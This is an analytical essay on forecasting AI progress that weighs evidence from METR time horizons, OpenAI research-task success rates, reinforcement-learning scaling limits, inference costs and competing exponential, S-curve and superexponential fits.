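These tests show that judgement lags behind coding, but not how fast judgement is improving. Models might have been much worse at the same tasks a year earlier. To learn whether the speed-up extends to judgement, METR would need to give the same tasks to a series of older and newer models and compare the rates of improvement. That would be difficult if no model produces a useful design, because scores near zero can hide progress just as scores near 100% can.

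### Success on real research tasks

Companies' records of their own work aren't artificial in the way benchmarks are. OpenAI's record shows that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones.

OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths, which are measured in the hours a person would need. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes a success as a task the agent completed without human intervention. This standard is strict because an agent that needs one hint fails, but it may also be lenient, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people later have to correct.

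OpenAI's earlier September report treated human help differently. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. The September charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, according to The Rundown AI. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so joining the two series would be a mistake.

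In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used this kind of data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart from ECI scores gives 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

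He also claimed that the gap is growing, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. If horizons at work are 33 times shorter but grow at the same rate as those on METR's tasks, they are about five doublings behind, which is a constant delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If horizons at work also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

Part of the gap in level comes from how people estimate task length. METR's hours are the time a newcomer to the project would need, and someone who knows the code may need as little as a tenth of that, as Naam acknowledged. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold. The benchmark side of his comparison is also extrapolated, but replacing it with the four hours METR measured for Mythos Preview still leaves a 15-fold gap at OpenAI, before any correction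 for familiarity with the code. On balance, the claim about level is sound. A benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an AI can reliably do several hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough test of the trend. The table uses METR's curve, as before, but adds two lower success rates to the 50% and 80% horizons estimated earlier. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

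| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3.1 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At an 80% success rate, progress was very slow and Naam's claim holds. At 50%, the rate METR uses for its headline figure, the horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6-month doubling time implies, and the gap widened by about half in seven months. At 35% there was almost no difference, and at 23% real work improved faster than the benchmark. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of fitted curve.

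The bottom row is also the least reliable, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the shorter group had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and its doubling time less than five months. Success rates on short tasks are a better basis for an 80% horizon than this extrapolation, and tracking them over a longer period would be a fair test of Naam's claim.

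The flatter October curve may be partly noise. On METR's tasks, Fithian found that giving every AI the same steepness predicted new results better than fitting each AI's steepness separately. If OpenAI's curve kept a constant steepness of 0.9, close to the value on METR's original tasks, the same four percentages would imply a doubling time of just under four months at every success rate. The curve for real research could still be flatter than the one for METR's tasks, for example if agents keep failing some short jobs because they lack information that only a colleague has.

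The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar reported success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like a change in ability. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and the hardest kind of coding made up the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. With an even split it would be 52%, even though the agents had not improved at either. This concern is realistic because The Rundown AI noted that monitoring and troubleshooting had grown as uses of agents at OpenAI. A change in the mix can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust an agent more may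 give it harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate.

Giving people the same task with different models removes this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model's advantage therefore carried over to work done with a person, but the pilot covered only one task, and a program can measure the result of that task.

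## Will the gains from reinforcement learning run out?

The compute used for reinforcement learning probably can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. It began as a tiny share of training compute, so large increases cost little, but it has been catching up with the rest. Several forecasters expected AI progress to slow once it caught up. By November 2026 the main public measures showed no clear slowdown, though some of the predictions are not yet due.

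### The catch-up argument

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a model and 1 unit for reinforcement learning, then increases the reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months.

| Month | Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

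The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to the total. By month 8, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and the next tenfold increase would require 5.5 times as much compute in total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. If that grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months instead of four.

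Starting from a share 100 times smaller would only double the time to parity. A company whose reinforcement learning compute began at 0.01% of its pretraining compute would reach parity after 16 months, compared with eight for a company that began at 1%. If pretraining compute also grew fivefold a year, the company that began at 1% would need about ten months.

To estimate the effect on the pace of progress, suppose METR's time horizon would double every seven months without the growth in reinforcement learning and doubles every four months with it. The three tenfold increases a year then add about 1.3 doublings a year. After parity, there are only 0.7 tenfold increases a year, which add 0.3 doublings, so the horizon doubles about every six months. Models keep the gains they have already made, so the result is mostly a one-off jump, with a small lasting increase in pace.

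In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* applied this argument to the leading companies. OpenAI had shown that o3, released only four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly referring to reasoning training. If such increases continued, Epoch AI expected compute for reasoning training to reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". It would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

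Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute o1 had used, so Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gave a share of 3.75% for R1-Zero. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would match pretraining compute in about three months from the first estimate and six from the second.

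Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" at which a new method could improve quickly because it was early on its scaling curve.

A forecaster responding to METR's January 2026 update expected progress to slow during 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, with the horizon eventually returning to its old seven-month doubling time. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still have left models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

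### What more reinforcement learning buys

The argument is strongest if each further gain needs many times more compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that multiple from two charts OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against compute per answer, each over a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

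Using a hundred times more compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while using a hundred times more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 points in training and 30 points when answering. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through training alone would take roughly 10,000 times the compute.

OpenAI's later chart for o3 had a similar slope, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also compared how many tokens the models needed to reach the same score. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

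He then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Two earlier studies suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the improvement from one such step. If reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, matching that improvement takes a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

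Ord estimated that by November 2025 developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning roughly a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its developer, xAI, was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that there was room for "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5.

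The figure of a million is very rough. It comes from multiplying several uncertain exchange rates, and one of the two earlier studies was about board games. The halved slope for reinforcement learning is better supported, but mostly by one company's results on one kind of mathematics problem.

The inefficiency plausibly arises because reinforcement learning gives a model little information per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token during most of pretraining. If it writes 10,000 tokens in reinforcement learning and receives only a pass or a fail, it learns at most 1 bit from the whole attempt. If it passes 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. The same number of pretraining tokens would offer about 30,000 bits.

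But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is facts and phrasing that won't help with a given task, whereas a pass or a fail is direct evidence of whether the model can do the task. That would explain how so little reinforcement learning produced such large gains at first.

### How a training run levels off

Khatri and colleagues studied the relationship between compute and performance directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). They trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-curve:

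R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after C units of reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is.

With B equal to 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, a model has made 10% of its total gain when compute reaches a third of C_mid, and 90% when it reaches three times C_mid. So 80% of the gain comes within a ninefold increase in compute. A further tenfold increase, to 30 times C_mid, adds only about 10%.

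When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve also closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning has a ceiling, but the ceiling is specific to a particular model, set of problems and training method, all of which a company can change. Khatri and colleagues said that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. They used about 53,000 problems and increased compute by training on them repeatedly.

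Changing the method alone made a large difference. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of one early version from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised final performance. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose them for their early results would run out of gains sooner.

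It is also hard to tell how far away a ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the flattening usually appears only late in training, after the point where most runs stop. Before that, a curve with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute brings the same gain, fitted about as well as the S-curve. Predictions were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, and less reliable in coding and planning. If compute grows fivefold a year, that doubling takes only five months.

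### Does the cost of running agents rise too?

If training gains become expensive, developers can still let models work for longer on each task. Ord doubted that this could continue cheaply, and asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether ever higher spending was producing the longer time horizons.

Longer tasks cost more, so Ord calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of an agent's attempt by the time the task takes a person. If an attempt at a two-hour task costs $20, the rate is $10 an hour, however long the agent runs.

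Ord read these rates off a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. At first, extra spending extends the horizon more than proportionally, so the hourly rate falls. The rate reaches a minimum, which he calls the "sweet spot", and then rises as further spending adds less and less to the horizon.

At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost much more near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour as its horizon levelled off, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total rose from about $10 to $240, nearly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Agents also fail about half the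 time on tasks at the edge of their horizon.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that rising spending drives part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further and further behind that trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he did not plot the rates against release dates, and that METR may have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, which could make the estimates several times too high. Without the OpenAI models, the pattern would be much weaker.

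Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which agreed that new abilities are often expensive at first but argued that their cost then falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell threefold over those eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

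Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was generally falling five- to tenfold each year. Costs fall because smaller models learn from the outputs of larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and both software and chips improve. If a new ability needs answers that cost 30 times as much, a decline at that rate cancels the increase in 18 to 25 months.

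High costs would therefore delay wide use of each ability without stopping progress at the frontier. The delay could be longer if prices fall more slowly. Epoch AI acknowledged that models below a certain size may be poor agents, and that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Newer models also don't always cost more per task. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 doubled its predecessor's performance on one agent benchmark at a lower cost per task. On average it needed 26% fewer steps to perform about as well. These are Anthropic's own figures, but a steady rise in hourly rates would produce the opposite.

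### Can developers raise the ceiling?

Epoch AI considered Ord's 10,000-fold figure shaky because he read it off a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better algorithms are also one way to get more from the same compute. Epoch AI noted that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study improved more than twice as fast, per tenfold increase in compute, as the GRPO method DeepSeek used.

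Doubling the slope on a logarithmic scale halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for a given gain, so a gain that took 10,000 times the compute would take only 100 times. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it is unclear whether frontier companies achieved a similar improvement. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, so some easy savings probably remained.

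Larger base models also increase the gains from reinforcement learning. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. This weakens the idea that progress slows once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. After that point a company has to increase both together, but the extra pretraining makes the reinforcement learning more productive.

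Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute could have caused Claude Mythos Preview's jump in capability, and that Anthropic might be unable to repeat it. Forecasting AI Futures also considered extra compute a likely factor, but reported that Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration over a longer period.

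New training environments may matter most. A model that has almost exhausted one set of problems can still improve on another. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on both mathematics and code, its performance on each followed a predictable curve. According to Epoch AI, much of the work after o1 and o3 went into applying reinforcement learning to new fields. If a company keeps adding fields, performance in each can level off while overall capability continues to rise.

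The supply of training environments could run out. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable problems are limited and that writing or generating enough varied ones might be hard. The shortage should be worst for work that no program can score, so progress could stall on tasks that require judgement while it continues in software.

### What if compute growth slows?

All these replies assume that companies can keep buying more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen to METR's trend if companies couldn't buy more.

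Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, and algorithms improve through experiments that need compute of their own, E:

Y = F(A · C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · growth rate of E

Here λ measures how much experiments contribute to progress, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, and the horizon rises as a power γ of training compute, then

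growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant γ using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. On a logarithmic plot, horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope of 0.45 means that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were converted from benchmark scores rather than measured directly.

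Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the flattening at the top, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grew from two years to seven.

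In the model, compute rather than researchers' time limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Including human staff made little difference, since halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

A bigger problem is that the model explains a steady trend, but since 2024 the horizon has grown much faster without a matching acceleration in compute. The forecaster who expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 pointed out that this implies companies can sometimes find a method, such as reinforcement learning, that raises capability while using only a fraction of their training compute. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is useful for estimating how a compute slowdown would affect ordinary progress, but not for predicting the next such method.

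### The predictions against the record

| Prediction | When due | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning reaches the scale of total training compute (Epoch AI, May 2025) | About mid-2026 | Apparently true of Grok 4; unknown elsewhere |
| Progress in reasoning models may then slow (Epoch AI) | From about mid-2026 | No clear sign |
| Cheap growth in reinforcement learning ends after one or two more jumps (Ord, November 2025) | No date | Companies have not published the data |
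| Horizon growth slows in 2026 or 2027 (early-2026 forecast) | End of 2027 | No clear sign in 2026 |
| Slower compute growth delays month-long tasks to 2033 (Whitfill and colleagues) | From 2028 | Not due |

The ECI gives the clearest test of the early predictions. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year, which is no slower than the trend since the first reasoning models. No model had beaten the June record by 1 September, but pauses of that length are normal. For example, the record rose only 0.3 points between early August and mid-November 2025, then about five points in a month.

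The same table shows that at least part of the progress since GPT-5 must have come from sources other than scaling reinforcement learning. The record rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3, with ten times the reinforcement learning, and 2.9 points from o3 to GPT-5, where Ord inferred a similar increase. Two more jumps of that size would add 6 to 9 points, but the record rose 12.5 points in the ten months after GPT-5. Ord may still be right that reinforcement learning is reaching its affordable limit, but overall progress did not slow when his estimate might suggest it would.

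METR's time horizons support the same conclusion, with more uncertainty. If the horizon had returned to a seven-month doubling time after GPT-5, it would have grown from 3.6 hours in August 2025 to about 8 hours in April 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The slower pace fits that measurement only if GPT-5's true horizon was at the very top of its confidence interval.

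Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours, while the old trend would have put it at a little over an hour by spring 2026. This is only one model, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. It counts against the view of some readers of METR's charts that the slowdown had already arrived at the 80% success rate, where the slope seemed to return to normal after o3. That view looked reasonable when Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes.

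The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 also counts against a slowdown, but less than it seems to, because an average that includes earlier, faster growth takes much longer to reveal a change. If the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months through 2024 and 2025, and then every seven months from January 2026, a single trend line covering the whole period would still show a doubling time of about four months.

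A speedup is most plausible on OpenAI's research tasks. The 50% horizon on these tasks doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, close to the six months in the example above for a company past parity. But OpenAI has no comparable record from 2025, so agents may already have been improving at this pace on real research.

Progress could still return to the trend of doubling every seven months in 2027. Even then, month-long tasks would arrive earlier than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and a month of work is 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings more. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach that horizon in spring 2028, about when OpenAI's projected compute growth starts to slow. If each takes 3.6 months, they would reach it in spring 2027.

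## Can the data tell exponential growth from an S-curve?

The data cannot distinguish exponential growth from an S-curve until growth has already slowed considerably. An S-curve looks like an exponential until it nears its midpoint, and the error bars on recent time horizons are much wider than the gap between the two curves. But new measurements can rule out particular curves. In 2026 they ruled out an S-curve that researchers had just fitted to METR's data, and they were also above METR's own exponential, which doubles every seven months.

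### The gap between the curves

The logistic S-curve can be written as

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/τ))

where L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and τ is the time constant, the time in which early growth multiplies the horizon by about 2.7. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost the same as the exponential L · e^((t − m)/τ). The doubling time of that exponential is 0.69 · τ, so a horizon that doubles every four months has a time constant of 5.8 months.

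| Time | If the early doubling time is four months | S-curve is below the exponential by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 time constants before the midpoint | 17 months before | 5% |
| 2 before | 12 months before | 12% |
| 1 before | 6 months before | 27% |
| Midpoint | – | 50% |
| 1 after | 6 months after | 73% |
| 2 after | 12 months after | 88% |

(The percentage in the last column is also the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached.)

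METR's interval is 2 to 8 hours for GPT-5 and 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A 27% shortfall is less than half a doubling, far too small to detect in one such measurement. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the S-curve's midpoint. Combining measurements of several models helps, but forecasters also have to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential would account for much of the gap.

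The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose the horizon is 5 hours and doubling every four months. If the ceiling is 100 hours (two and a half weeks of work), the S-curve is now 5% below the exponential and will reach its midpoint in 17 months. If the ceiling is 10,000 hours (about five years of work), the S-curve is 0.05% below the exponential and will reach its midpoint in almost four years. No current test could distinguish the two cases.

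The blogger titotal describes this problem in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, using RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. A logistic curve fitted to the scores implied that AI had almost reached the highest possible score by mid-2025. titotal did not believe this result, and concluded that data alone rarely show where a logistic curve will level off until it has clearly passed its midpoint.

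### A midpoint in June 2025

Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve in the appendix to METR's original paper and found a midpoint far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which means that growth on their curve had already begun to level off.

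The result depends heavily on the scale used for the fit. METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself and minimised the squared error, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. For example, a 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds about 190 to the total squared error, while a tenfold miss on GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds adds only 20.

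The S-curve can therefore match the latest models closely while fitting the older ones badly. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The measured horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. A curve with that midpoint and a ceiling of 3.3 hours, drawn through GPT-4o's 9 minutes, would give GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes.

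On a logarithmic chart, an S-curve of this kind bends downwards from the start, and at its midpoint the horizon takes twice as long to double as it did early on. METR's chart bent upwards in 2024, which a single S-curve in hours can't reproduce, even if it fits the following months well.

Later models soon exceeded the ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 2025 tasks was 4.8 hours, slightly above the ceiling, but the lower end of the interval was under two hours, so that result alone did not refute the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which included estimates for Opus 4.5, came out on 29 January, and Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February.

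Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was far above the ceiling, but METR measured it on the 2026 tasks, which also gave GPT-5 a longer horizon. On those tasks, a midpoint in June 2025 would imply a ceiling of between 4 and 7 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so its horizon could still be below the ceiling. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and its interval, 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, is entirely above the 4-to-7-hour range.

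### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, one for what the base model can do and one for what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is base capability and r is reasoning capability, which is zero for models that don't use reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. The two parts multiply because reasoning helps a good base model much more than a weak one.

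They tried S-curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) for b and r. The S-curves gave a midpoint of 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept overall capability growing.

They compared the fits by the average squared error in the horizon. The last column gives the square root of that average, assuming the horizons are in minutes.

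| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | Passes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Passes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

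The comparison is weak evidence for Ge and colleagues' conclusion that, within their model, S-curves were more plausible than exponentials. The single S-curve has the lowest error because it was the only curve chosen to minimise that error. The version with exponentials can reproduce METR's line almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large. The difference must therefore come largely from how the researchers fitted it, not from its shape.

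All these errors were also measured on the same models used to fit the curves. The two-part model uses six parameters to describe the trend, while a straight line on the logarithmic scale uses two. At most seven of the 15 models used reasoning, and the midpoint of the reasoning curve is more than six months after the last of them. Ge and colleagues acknowledged the in-sample testing, the extra parameters and the unequal comparison. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

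They also proved a theorem about multiplying S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Suppose there are three technologies, each growing by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time until it levels off. Their product first grows by a factor of e³ per unit of time, then by e² after the first technology levels off, then by e, and then stops growing. The product can grow for a long time, but its percentage growth never increases. The theorem therefore can't explain why progress sped up in 2024, while the two-part model can, because its reasoning term starts with the first reasoning models.

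So their argument is mostly about new technologies. If growth continues only because developers keep finding new methods as the old ones run out, anyone who forecasts exponential growth is assuming that developers will keep finding them. Ge and colleagues wrote that the question is whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that people can answer it only with knowledge of the field.

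The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, so earlier results could not be used to distinguish them. At a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2.3 hours to about 6 hours by June 2026. The two-part model's forecast could then rise by less than a factor of four, and probably by only about two, so its ceiling is below 25 hours and probably nearer 12.

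*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is above the highest possible ceiling, though METR used a new set of tasks and the figure is second-hand. If the figure is roughly right, the two-part model has failed as well, unless we add a third S-curve for the progress since. But if we add an S-curve for every new burst of progress, no measurement could count against the theory.

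METR's long-run exponential trend was also too low. Early in 2026, a forecaster calculated that it implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace, but soon wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she thought even that was too low. The 2026 results are therefore evidence of faster growth than either forecast allowed, but they don't show that growth is exponential.

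Ge and colleagues' argument later appeared as a position paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is firmer than the old one, but the goal stated in the abstract is still to show that existing forecasts are fragile. Ge and colleagues also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Faster than exponential

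*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The forecast behind it gave roughly 40% probability to each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before, and about the same to ordinary exponential growth. The forecast started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months.

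If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take T₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1. Solving for n gives the horizon at time t:

h(t) = h₀ · (1 − 0.1 · t/T₀)^(−6.58)

The bracket reaches zero when t is ten times T₀, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite. After that, the formula produces meaningless complex numbers.

| Months after the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
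|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

A year after the forecast, the two curves are only about 20% apart. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, from around that time, was about four hours, above both curves. But one reading isn't enough to tell such close curves apart. Two years after the forecast, they would differ by almost a factor of four.

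titotal pointed out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a "superhuman coder" (an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply) was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035. A curve can be a reasonable approximation for a few years even if it breaks down later, but its shape then needs good evidence.

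One of the forecasters' arguments for it was that long tasks may need few skills beyond those for medium ones. They suggested that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so this matches the 10% rule. titotal replied that the opposite could be true for AI, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long project requires experience. Neither side had measurements of how difficulty grows beyond a week.

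Another argument was the speed-up of 2024 and 2025, but that is equally consistent with a jump or a new constant pace. The forecasters also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its pretraining ended, while Grok 3 took only one month. titotal noticed that shorter delays instead make progress look faster than it was. The two releases were 23 months apart, but the models finished pretraining about 29 months apart, so a true doubling time of five months would look like four on a chart of release dates. This calculation overstates the effect if GPT-4 improved between the end of pretraining and its release. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

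The forecasters were unsure about the argument that a sufficiently capable AI must have an infinite horizon. METR counts the share of tasks an AI completes, without adjusting for how often people fail, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if it failed more often on longer tasks.

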